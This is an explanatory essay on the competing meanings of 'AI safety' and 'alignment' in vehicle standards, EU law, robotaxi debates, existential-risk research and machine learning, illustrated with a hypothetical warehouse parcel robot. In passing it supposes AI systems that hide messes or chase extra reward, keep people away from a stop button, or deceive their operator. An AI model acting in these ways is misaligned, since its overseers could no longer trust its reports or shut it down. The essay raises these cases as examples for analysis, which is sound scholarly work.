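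In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which addresses learned components. Its introduction describes it as "a framework for managing AI safety". The framework adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. It covers the risk that AI elements cause undesired vehicle behaviour, and developers can use it to support what the scope statement calls a "safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk".

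"AI safety" in this sense usually means evidence that a learned component does not make the vehicle too dangerous. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the purpose of ISO/PAS 8800 as ensuring that AI components do not compromise the safety of the system around them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the approach to a simple component, software that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery, where the software's goals are not a concern.

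Suppliers to the industry write in the same way. Visage Technologies' *What ISO/PAS 8800 Means for AI Safety in Autonomous Industrial Vehicles* gives the example of a perception system that mistakes a pile of construction material for the ground because its training data lacked similar examples. In its words, "Nothing failed. Yet the machine still makes an unsafe decision." The software-testing supplier Parasoft writes on its site that a "key idea in AI safety" is that a vehicle as a whole can be safe even if its model sometimes makes mistakes. For example, if a learned component tells a car to drive at 80 miles per hour through a residential area, a separate speed control can compare the command with map data and block it.

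The following table applies the three ISO documents to four events in the warehouse, as if the parcel robot were a road vehicle.

| Event | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brake jams | Yes | No | No |
| The brakes work, but nobody specified them for wet floors | No | Yes | No |
| A learned detector overlooks a kneeling worker | No | Yes | Yes |
| A memory chip fails and corrupts the learned detector's output | Yes | No | Yes |

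ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that fall outside ISO 21448. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 does not apply because the unit does not have to perceive the car's surroundings.

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) isn't limited to vehicles. It distinguishes three uses of AI. AI can carry out a safety function, such as detecting a person in a robot's path. It can also control a machine that a conventional safety function guards, as Parasoft's speed control does. And engineers can use AI to help design safety functions. How much evidence they need about the AI depends on its use, since a failure of a learned route planner is much less serious if a conventional brake still works.

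Standards committees are already replacing both documents. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered a project for a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose first part will define the vocabulary. Its scope is vehicle-level risk "due to AI errors", so "AI safety" in the planned title has the same meaning as before. The successor to TR 5469 is a series of technical specifications numbered 22440. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples of application.

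ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, because engineers are supposed to have done it for the whole vehicle under the other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 therefore assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand control back to the driver on request. Without that conversion, a developer can show that a detector meets its target and still not know whether the target is strict enough.

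### Five percent and one in a billion

The National Academies committee's comparison of image classifiers with safety-critical systems shows how much a component's target depends on the rest of the vehicle. In one version, the committee compares an ImageNet error rate of 5 percent, which it calls excellent, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems, and concludes that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap.

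The two figures may not even have the same unit. The ImageNet figure is a number of errors per picture, and the committee gives no unit for the other. Engineers usually state such failure rates per hour of operation. (The committee also restates its requirement as 99.99999999 percent, which is one failure in ten billion.)

Converting the picture error to an hourly rate makes the gap larger. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and a detector with a 5 percent error rate gets 1,800 of them wrong. That is 1.8 trillion times one billionth of a failure per hour. The ratio is still not meaningful, because most of those errors would not make the car do anything dangerous. A single error among many correct detections may not affect the brakes.

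*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how an engineer can set a target for the component instead, using the example of a camera system that must recognise stop signs. The engineer starts with the vehicle and sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. From the number of signs the car is likely to pass, the engineer then calculates the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. Because the camera captures each sign in many successive pictures, the engineer also considers how many of these must show the sign for the car to respond in time, and how far away the car must be when it begins to brake.

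The component must therefore correctly detect a stop sign in 95 percent of pictures when one is within 80 metres. This allows it to be wrong 5 percent of the time, the same error rate that the National Academies committee presents as far too high. Hawkins adds requirements on where the component places a sign and on how often it reports one that isn't there, because a car that stops without reason may cause a rear-end collision.

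Taking repeated pictures can make a car much less likely to miss a sign. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres in four seconds. At ten pictures a second, it has 40 chances to detect the sign in that distance. If each picture had an independent 5 percent chance of a miss, the probability of seven misses in a row, starting from any given picture, would be 0.05⁷, slightly less than one in a billion.

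But the misses are not independent. A branch that covers a sign may cover it in every picture. Suppose one sign in a thousand is so faded that the detector always misses it. Those signs add only a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate per picture, so the detector could still meet the 95 percent requirement. But a car that passes 500 stop signs every 1,000 miles would miss one completely every 2,000 miles on average. A developer therefore has to test the detector over the car's whole approach to a sign, as well as on separate pictures.

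The committee is right that a good ImageNet score does not make a detector fit for a safety-critical job, but the committee's figures do not show how far short the detector falls. That depends on how the vehicle uses the detector, how the detector's mistakes cluster, and whether anything else would catch them.

### "Safety component" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on the makers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that serve as a **safety component** of a product. The original act of 2024 defined this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. This included parts that have some other job but are dangerous when they fail, whereas an engineer might reserve the term for protective devices such as the parcel robot's stop circuit.

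ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. It narrows the concept, since features that merely assist users or optimise performance are no longer automatically high-risk, provided that their failure or malfunction does not endanger health or safety, according to Mondaq's legal summary *EU AI Act*. Software that chooses the parcel robot's shortest route might qualify, though less clearly if the route leads through a crowded corridor. Software that detects people in the robot's path would not qualify, because its failure could endanger them.

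The wording about failure can confuse readers trained on the vehicle standards. Under ISO 21448, a detector that misses a kneeling worker because its training data contained no kneeling workers has an insufficiency, but it hasn't necessarily malfunctioned. Under the software engineering definition above, it has failed if it was required to detect such workers.

According to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the amendment also means that machinery and its AI safety components are no longer directly subject to the act's high-risk rules. This would include the parcel robot. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. The article gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages.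 It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no rules of its own on matters such as the quality of the AI's data.

Mondaq says the same change removes duplicate duties and keeps an equivalent level of protection. The practical difference may be smaller than the critics suggest, at least at first, because the amendment also postponed the act's duties for AI safety components in products to 2 August 2028. Even without the change, the stricter rules would not have applied to forklifts before then. Whether workers lose protection after that date depends on what the Commission writes and when.

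### Driverless cars and the case for new definitions

Companies that run driverless cars often promote a simpler criterion than any of the standards, which is that their cars should crash less than people do. The industry calls this **positive risk balance**. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper by several companies, defines it as a lower remaining risk in traffic, including fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. A 2017 report by a German government ethics commission included the idea among its proposals. Koopman and Widen (2024) found that both Waymo and Cruise made it their main public measure of safety.

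The criterion is appealing because a car that passes it saves lives compared with the drivers it replaces. But a fair comparison is difficult because driverless cars may use different roads, at different times and in better weather than the average driver. Averages can also hide who is hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine that automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people used to die each year, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would now die, 40 of them pedestrians. The risk balance would be positive, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

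Regulators do not always judge a system by its overall effect on safety either. The United States road safety agency, NHTSA, looks for specific defects and patterns of accidents. One recall concerned driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study found that this behavior reduced rear-end collisions and made traffic safer overall, people would still see a system that automates breaking the law as an unreasonable risk.

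They base their wider argument on incidents. In one, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. San Francisco's emergency responders also reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and later fire department reports raised the figure to 74. Many robotaxis had stopped where they were to avoid a crash. No report definitively showed that anyone was harmed as a result, but a stationary car can delay a fire engine on its way to someone who needs help.

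The case of the dragged pedestrian is weaker evidence against the existing definitions than it may seem. ISO 26262 might not cover it if the car pulled over exactly as its designers intended. But if a car moves without establishing where an injured person is, either a requirement is missing or the car's perception is inadequate, and ISO 21448 covers both. Her case shows that the developers did not manage to apply an existing concept in time.

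The fire department's reports are harder to fit into the standards. A car that stops when it is unsure does what a cautious engineer would want, but the danger arises elsewhere in the city. The figure of 74 does not measure how often human drivers get in the way, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make all these kinds of mistakes. Still, a human driver who blocks a fire engine can usually understand a firefighter shouting at them to move.

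Koopman and Widen point out that human drivers used to do work that nobody wrote down. Drivers cope with surprises, notice when conditions are too bad to continue, make room for others and obey the law. A safety case that covers a car only in a "given environment" relies on somebody to keep the car in that environment. A driverless car has to do this itself, even when it rains heavily on a day forecast to be sunny.

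Their proposed definitions replace a limit on risk with a set of **safety constraints**, limits that stakeholders impose on risk or other aspects of the system. A system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all of them. The absence of unreasonable risk and a positive risk balance can each be one constraint among several. **Loss** now includes damage to society outside the vehicle, which would cover a blocked fire engine. **Risk** now includes patterns of losses and how much they matter to those affected, so a developer would have to consider, for example, that 11 of the 74 incidents occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The definition of a safety case no longer mentions a given environment.

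This resembles safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent may pursue its reward only within limits. Koopman and Widen's constraints are much harder to write as numbers, and they can conflict. Firefighters may want a confused robotaxi to leave the lane at once, while the injured pedestrian needed it to stay still. If no car could satisfy every stakeholder, no car would be acceptable, and the definitions don't explain whose constraint should be relaxed. Koopman and Widen present the definitions as the start of a discussion.

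An engineer could object that the current definitions are already broad enough, since "valid societal moral concepts" might well include letting fire engines through. Koopman and Widen reply that companies that mainly want to comply with a standard have a strong incentive to interpret its terms in the cheapest way. This incentive is a good reason to write the wider duties down, but some of them could be added as requirements without changing the meaning of "safety". For example, a rule that a robotaxi must leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on would help firefighters under either set of definitions.

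## "AI safety" among researchers concerned with advanced AI

Researchers worried about superintelligent machines were using the phrase "AI safety" long before it appeared in the title of a car standard. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a new science of safety engineering for intelligent machines as an alternative to machine ethics, which tries to build machines that make moral decisions. In a later interview with him, MIRI, a research institute that studies very advanced AI, quoted his view that people need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding".

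Yampolskiy challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove their own safety even while repeatedly improving themselves. This is harder than what the control theorist attempts, because a proof about the parcel robot's brakes relies on a fixed model of the robot, while a machine that rewrites its own software changes what the proof describes. A functional safety engineer would also have had little to work with, because nobody had built such a machine and there were no failure rates to estimate.

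### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

David Krueger, a researcher concerned with human extinction from AI, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people who shared his concern adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make that concern more respectable. He says they widened the term to include problems such as "making self-driving cars not crash", and gives the example of a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities.

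*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. It notes that public discussions often refer to the effort to reduce accidents as "AI safety". Its main example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. The robot might also throw away somebody's phone because it can't keep asking people what belongs to them, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or clean a factory using habits that were only safe in an office.

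None of these accidents requires a superintelligent robot. Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of superintelligence can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They contrasted their work on modern machine learning with that of two neighbouring communities, the engineers who verify aircraft collision avoidance and the "futurist community", including MIRI.

So Krueger is right about the breadth, but the paper offers less support for his account of the motive. Amodei and colleagues said they chose the problems because researchers could already run experiments on them and the results would probably help with both short-term and long-term risks. In a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute (2016), Amodei traced his interest in AI safety to the often mundane things that can go wrong once AI controls robots, cars and other physical machines. He also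 mentioned how quickly the systems were advancing. The two accounts are compatible, since a community can gain respectability from a paper written for other reasons. Krueger was close to these events and gave feedback on the paper, but his account is one person's recollection.

The research under the label has also changed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, found that a significant portion of the papers it selected concerned safe reinforcement learning. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by topic and year. In 2020, 56 percent were about understanding how models work, and another 18 percent were about agent foundations, the most theoretical topic. By 2025, these shares had fallen to 33 percent and less than 1 percent, while work on robustness, defences, control of capabilities and threat modelling had risen from 18 to 60 percent. According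 to the paper, shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, but it plausibly links the change to the spread of chatbots that people could attack and developers had to protect.

### "Existential safety" and "alignment"

Once "AI safety" covered both crashes and extinction, readers could no longer tell from the term which one a paper was about. Some people began to distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" safety. Krueger objects that the short-term category lumped crash prevention together with research on fairness and accountability, although the two fields were almost entirely separate. "Long-term" also implied that the risk of extinction was far off.

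In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) used the term **existential safety** to mean preventing human extinction. They focused on extinction because it is more concrete than other global catastrophes and because people broadly agree that it matters. They considered the AI systems of 2020 too limited to pose a risk of extinction, but saw two ways that work on those systems could be relevant to that risk.

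Work on ordinary safety problems is one way to affect existential safety. A method that stops driverless cars from killing people might also work on far more capable systems, which would improve existential safety. If it doesn't carry over, it can create a false sense of security. For example, a speed limiter on a parcel robot protects people partly because the robot cannot remove it. A more capable machine might be able to, and engineers who had relied on limiters for years might not think to check whether it could.

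The other is through problems that people do not usually call safety problems, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Critch and Krueger argued that these could become matters of existential safety if AI systems gained enough influence over the world. They compared such systems to human institutions, which can already endanger the public when nobody governs them well.

Other researchers in the same community used "alignment" for the narrower problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with its makers' goals or humanity's interests. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" for technical work on extinction risk. He says the associations have since reversed. A researcher recently told him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", whereas five years earlier the same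 person might have said the opposite.

The broad use of "AI safety" also survived. At the British government's AI Safety Institute, Krueger worked with another research director, Yarin Gal, who called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI *existential* safety researcher. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term even more broadly. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), the report's 2025 edition counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", such as cyberattacks and disinformation, as part of safety. In those cases the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

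### The product sense and semantic safety

AI companies often call the models they sell "safe" if they decline harmful requests and do not produce harmful content. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, developers test for this by checking whether a language model will produce hate speech or explain how to synthesise a dangerous chemical. They also use red teams, testers who play the part of ill-intentioned users. To make a model decline such requests, developers remove dangerous material from its training data, train it further on people's judgements of its answers, and filter its inputs and outputs.

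A model that refused every request would be safe by this test, just as a parcel robot that never left its charging point would never hit anyone. Developers therefore also have to check that the model still answers harmless questions.

OpenAI's use of "safety" has moved from the research sense towards the product sense. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traced "safety" through the company's publications and website. Mentions were rare in 2016–2018. In 2019 the word was tied to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Phrases such as "safety bounty" and "safety incident" appeared between 2020 and 2022. Use rose fivefold in 2023–2024, when the word often appeared beside words for risk and governance. By mid-2025 typical phrases were "safety check" and "safety testing". The company's use of "policy" also shifted from the reinforcement learning meaning to governance.

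When a company decides what counts as safe, it also decides what it has to test. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) therefore treats the public safety documents of leading AI companies both as technical descriptions and as a way for the companies to establish authority and legitimacy.

The product sense has entered robotics through robots that use large models, whose developers now distinguish **semantic safety** from **physical safety**. Physical safety concerns how the robot moves, including whether it keeps clear of people and limits the force of contact. Semantic safety depends on what an instruction means and what objects it involves. Suppose the parcel robot's maker adds a language model, and a worker tells the robot to leave a box of solvents beside a heater. The robot could keep half a metre from everyone, brake on time and set the box down gently, and still start a fire.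 A barrier function based only on distance and speed would not prevent this.

Refusing a request is also harder for a robot than for a chatbot. A chatbot's refusal usually leaves the world unchanged, but a robot may recognise the danger only after it has picked up the load. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that stopping suddenly is not a passive act for a machine carrying a heavy box. A semantically safe parcel robot would need to know not to put solvents by the heater and also have somewhere safe to put them.

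### Safety and security

Lin and colleagues distinguish "AI safety" from "AI security" by whether anyone intends the harm. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience to deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice wants to send to Bob over a line where noise may garble it. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something has changed. The checksum does not help against an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares only with Bob.

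The parcel robot needs both safety and security if it receives commands by radio. A checksum would detect a command garbled by interference from a nearby motor, but a prankster could still send false commands with valid checksums. The two properties also affect each other. If the prankster drives the robot into someone, a security breach has caused the kind of accident that safety engineers try to prevent.

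Misuse is harder to classify. If a chatbot plans a burglary for anyone who asks, somebody intends harm, but nobody has attacked the chatbot. Amodei and colleagues called the use of an AI system to attack other people *abuse*, and an attack on the system itself a matter of *security*. An AI system that deliberately deceived its own operator would also be hard to classify. Lin and colleagues would count it under safety, because they treat misaligned objectives as a flaw inside the system.

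*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) compares AI safety with cybersecurity by how much damage a failure does. It rates failures of narrow AI, which does a limited range of tasks, as about as serious as cybersecurity failures, but treats failures of general AI as fundamentally different.

The terms have also changed in government. Fearnley and Habli note in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the UK's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. Krueger links some of this rebranding to political attacks on the older term. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, an institute that studied only security would stop studying systems that go wrong without an attacker. The name change might not show in Chinese, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

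### Three proposals for the label

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI. Such harm includes extinction and terrorism as well as biased hiring software, breaches of privacy and economic harm. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

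Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety is broad but does not cover every moral question about AI. Some people object to a company's power over them even if the company never harms them. Others value an explanation of a decision for its own sake, or want justice for harm that has already happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place these concerns mostly outside AI safety, along with research on how AI could help people flourish.

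A second proposal limits the label to catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its defenders can point out that engineers made cars and aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but nobody could study human extinction afterwards. Lowering the probability of extinction by even one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average in a population of eight billion. Critch and Krueger quote an argument that the market undersupplies this kind of protection because nobody who pays for it gets a noticeable benefit. A problem that is neglected under ordinary incentives may need its own field, with a name that doesn't also cover more immediate problems.

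In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), the journalist Reed Albergotti argues on practical grounds for a narrower label. He compares AI safety with workplace safety in the United States, where the agency that protects workers from physical harm does not also have to prevent discrimination and layoffs. He argues that no profession can deal with every effect of AI, and that people who try to keep criminals from building bioweapons should probably not also oversee the ethnic diversity of generated pictures. In the same article, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study replies that the term has always covered a mixture of issues. Usage since at least 2016 supports her claim, but it does not settle how people should use the term now.

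The third proposal makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. Some researchers only want the AI field to borrow safety engineering's methods, while others hold that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses them. The strength of this view is that it requires anyone who calls a system safe to say which harm they mean, in what setting, how likely it is and what the evidence is. Fearnley and Habli note that international standards already use the engineering concept of safety, and that compliance with those standards often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

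*Risk of What?* (2025), a preprint written from the standpoint of system safety, recommends that safety engineers consider non-physical as well as physical harms when a system uses AI. It advises against adding systemic harms, meaning the ways AI can reinforce unjust patterns across a society. An engineer can ask how often a chatbot will cause a user serious distress, but it is much less clear what the corresponding failure rate would be for damage to democracy.

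### The argument for the broad label

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of "AI safety" people would do best to adopt, and do not claim to discover what the term really means. They think the concept should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help to reduce harm from AI.

They have a good case on the first task. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training data contained both. A definition limited to catastrophes would include research on the bomb instructions but exclude research on the hate speech, even if the two used identical methods. It would also exclude much of the field's central technical work, which is about present systems. A definition based on engineering would exclude both theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power and proposals to license the training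 of very large models.

An engineer could dispute that last point by arguing that someone who asks whether a machine might seek power is identifying a hazard, even if they use philosophical methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate part of this reply, saying that if any work that helps prevent harm counts as engineering, the engineering definition no longer differs from their own.

They compare how well three imaginary research communities would reduce harm. The first chooses projects and consults experts according to how much harm each could help prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically exclude some useful work.

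They add that researchers can study existing systems more easily than future ones, and can judge the results better. In the community concerned only with future catastrophe, a researcher who experimented on a present model would have to argue that the findings will apply to later ones. Two papers might report much the same experiment, but only researchers already worried about catastrophe would bother to make that argument, so only their paper would count as safety research. Companies could also talk about future disasters while resisting rules on present harms.

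Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. They argue that work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it promised to prevent the most harm. They suspect, however, that it would not have more merit than other work.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because the comparison assumes that the community with the broad label chooses on merit, which a label cannot ensure. Suppose a funder has to choose between a project that will measurably reduce biased loan refusals within a year and one that may slightly lower the chance of losing control of a system nobody has built. Ranking them by merit requires an estimate of that chance, and experts disagree about it enormously. Without a reliable estimate, the funder may well choose the project with visible results. This is more likely because, as Harding and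 Kirk-Giannini themselves observe, work on existing systems is easier to assess.

The comparison also leaves out everyone else who works on harm from AI. If "AI safety" meant only catastrophe, researchers on bias would still have their own conferences and could still advise governments under another name. The relevant measure is the total harm all these fields prevent, and separate fields might prevent more than a merged one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer that governments listen to people who work under the "AI safety" label, so those outside it lose influence. That is plausible, but they support this claim about government behaviour with reasoning rather than measurements.

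Some of their recommendations make sense without this step, whatever the field is called. They want researchers who study deception by AI to draw on work about misinformation, and those who study toxic language to follow research on the inner workings of models. Their proposal that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams depends much more on the doubtful premise, since a merged team could spend nearly all its time on whichever problem is in the news.

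### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, ask how the meaning has changed and take no position on whether the change is good. They borrow the term **concept creep** from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" referred to repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The term later spread *horizontally* to new kinds of behaviour, such as intimidation online or between adults at work, and *vertically* to milder acts, including some that were neither repeated nor intended.

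Their baseline is the usual definition of safety in safety science, the absence of unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They compare this with recent statements by governments, research institutes and AI researchers.

They find horizontal creep towards both systemic injustice and existential risk. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, for instance, listed bias and labour market disruption among the societal harms to consider. They also find vertical creep in the treatment of mental health. Safety engineers have long counted trauma and other severe psychological injuries as harms, but researchers now propose safety tests for language models that cover users' emotional wellbeing.

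Fearnley and Habli see advantages in defining safety broadly. Engineers may notice harms that a narrow analysis would miss, and people who write safety cases have to state which harms they mean. The disadvantages include disputes within the field and a concept too broad to guide anyone. Developers may also engage in "safetywashing", presenting an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress in safety.

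The study shows that people now apply "safety" to AI much more widely than safety engineers traditionally did. Fearnley and Habli chose their examples and did not count uses over time, so the study does not show how quickly this happened or how common the wider uses are. The result also depends on their baseline, safety science, which makes existential risk a late addition. If the history instead starts with Yampolskiy's use of "AI safety", existential risk was included from the start and self-driving cars were added later.

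Whether extinction is a new *kind* of harm is also debatable, since death has always been central to safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value and meaning. Their case for a new kind of harm is therefore stronger for a future in which people survive without control over their lives than for one in which a machine kills them.

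### Which of the robot's failures count

The following table shows whether work to prevent each of five failures of the parcel robot would count as AI safety under the three proposals and in the product sense. The robot here includes the added language model.

| Failure | All harm from AI | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Safety engineering | Product sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It skids on a wet floor and hits a worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
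| It obeys an instruction to leave solvents by a heater | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder takes over its radio link and drives it at people | Yes | No | Yes, if engineers include security | No |
| Its camera records workers' breaks, and a manager cuts their pay | Yes | No | Traditionally no | No |
| It learns to keep people away from its stop button | Yes | Only as a small model of a larger danger | Yes | No |

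The skid is probably the most likely of these to injure someone, but two of the four senses don't cover it. A company could truthfully report that its robot had passed every safety test for harmful requests, and a customer could wrongly conclude that the robot would stop in time on a wet floor.

Even people who favour a broad definition disagree about the camera. Under the approach in *Risk of What?*, serious distress to a particular worker might count as a non-physical harm, but a general shift of power from staff to employers would not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include the lost pay in AI safety. But if a worker objects that the manager has no right to watch, whether or not watching harms anyone, they would treat the objection as a question of legitimacy, outside AI safety.

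## Alignment: goals, requirements and matched data

Alignment is a relation between two things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that AI researchers disagree about both. Some want to match a system's goals to its operator's wishes. Others want to match a model's answers to what its users ask for, or a product's effects to society's interests. A roboticist may only want to match camera images to distances from a laser scanner.

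### What the operator wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, who works on risks from advanced AI, calls a system aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. Researchers now call this **intent alignment**. It depends on the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned despite its mistake, and learning its employer's preference would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

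By this definition, a parcel robot that goes to the wrong dock because it misread a label is aligned, while one that knows which dock the operator means but goes to another for more reward is misaligned. Someone who saw only where the parcels ended up could not tell the two robots apart.

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he considers "what H wants", where H is the operator, even harder to define. The training objective is not enough to determine what a system is trying to do. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but people do not aim to have as many children as possible. The concept also hardly applies to systems with very low abilities. A simple parcel carrier is probably one of these, so it makes more sense to discuss its alignment once it has the added language model and can understand what people ask of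 it.

Christiano had earlier used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "the control problem" for the problem of coping with an AI system whose preferences may differ from its operator's. Control theorists could easily misread the phrase, because they call any task of steering a system by feedback a control problem. Locking the AI system in a secure box is one way to cope, but Christiano doesn't count that as alignment, because alignment means avoiding a difference in preferences.

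### Instructions, values and the whole field

Language models gave the word "alignment" an everyday commercial use. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), David Krueger recalls that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had only learned to predict the next word in internet text. It could translate "apple" into French if the user typed a list of fruits with their French names and left the one for "apple" blank at the end, but it did not follow plain instructions. Further training taught it to act as if it wanted to follow them.

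Jha and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on this kind of training, which says that models whose answers are untruthful, toxic or unhelpful "are not aligned with their users". This sense is broader than Christiano's because it also covers mistakes. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one is misaligned with its users, even if it is trying to help.

A model can also follow instructions whether or not the request is acceptable. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) explains that developers train a model to give a high probability to the words of demonstration answers. The same method can teach it to write a helpful tutorial or a deceptive phishing email.

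**Value alignment** requires a system to act according to human values. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes it from alignment with instructions, intentions and preferences, and says that a value-aligned system must tell right from wrong. Suppose a manager asks the parcel robot to film workers on their breaks. A robot aligned with the manager's intent would film them, while one aligned with human values might refuse. The designers of the second robot would first have to decide whose values count, since the manager and the workers disagree.

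Values also change, and AI systems can help to change them. Gerrit Großmann, a computer scientist, calls this "performative target shift" in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). For example, workers who spend years beside robots that never give way might come to think it normal for people to wait for machines. The robots, which violated the old norm, would then comply with a new one that their own behaviour had helped to create.

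Jha and colleagues describe a further sense of misalignment, in which a system is misaligned if its outputs create, continue or worsen harmful trends in society. Alignment then applies to the system in its social setting. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its makers intended, can still be misaligned in this sense.

Krueger says that people have used "alignment" to mean the whole community that tries to keep AI from destroying humanity, and any technical work with that aim. Someone who designs a secure box to contain a dangerous system would be working "in alignment" in this sense, although Christiano's definition excludes such work.

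The same change can improve alignment in one sense and worsen it in another. A language model that invents fewer facts is better aligned in the sense of being a reliable tool, but Jha and colleagues note that researchers who fear an AI takeover may object to the change because it also makes the model more competent. Similarly, if the parcel robot gets better at predicting where people will walk, it can avoid them more reliably, but it could also use those predictions to keep them away from its stop button.

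### Calibration, representations and data

Researchers in robotics and machine learning also use "alignment" for technical tasks unrelated to goals. To combine camera pictures with laser measurements, the parcel robot's software needs the relative position and angle of the two sensors. Engineers align the sensors by measuring these. If the camera points one degree away from the angle recorded in the software, a worker 10 metres away appears about 17 centimetres to one side of their true position. Engineers can correct this error by adjusting the camera or updating the calibration file.

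In machine learning, "alignment" can mean matching the representations of different kinds of data. A model that handles both words and pictures turns each into a list of numbers, and training brings the list for a picture of a forklift close to the list for the word "forklift". *VLSA* (2025) includes this "multimodal alignment" among the advances behind recent robot models, but says that most of these models overlook safety. A robot can recognize a forklift and still drive into it, so this kind of alignment does not ensure safety.

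Researchers also align data sets. If they trained the parcel robot in a simulator with even lighting and spotless floors, they can adjust the simulated pictures, or the way the model processes them, until their statistics resemble those of real pictures. This reduces distribution shift, the difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. But the quality of the match depends on which real pictures they use. If none of them shows a kneeling worker, the detector may still overlook one.

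### "Safety alignment" for robots

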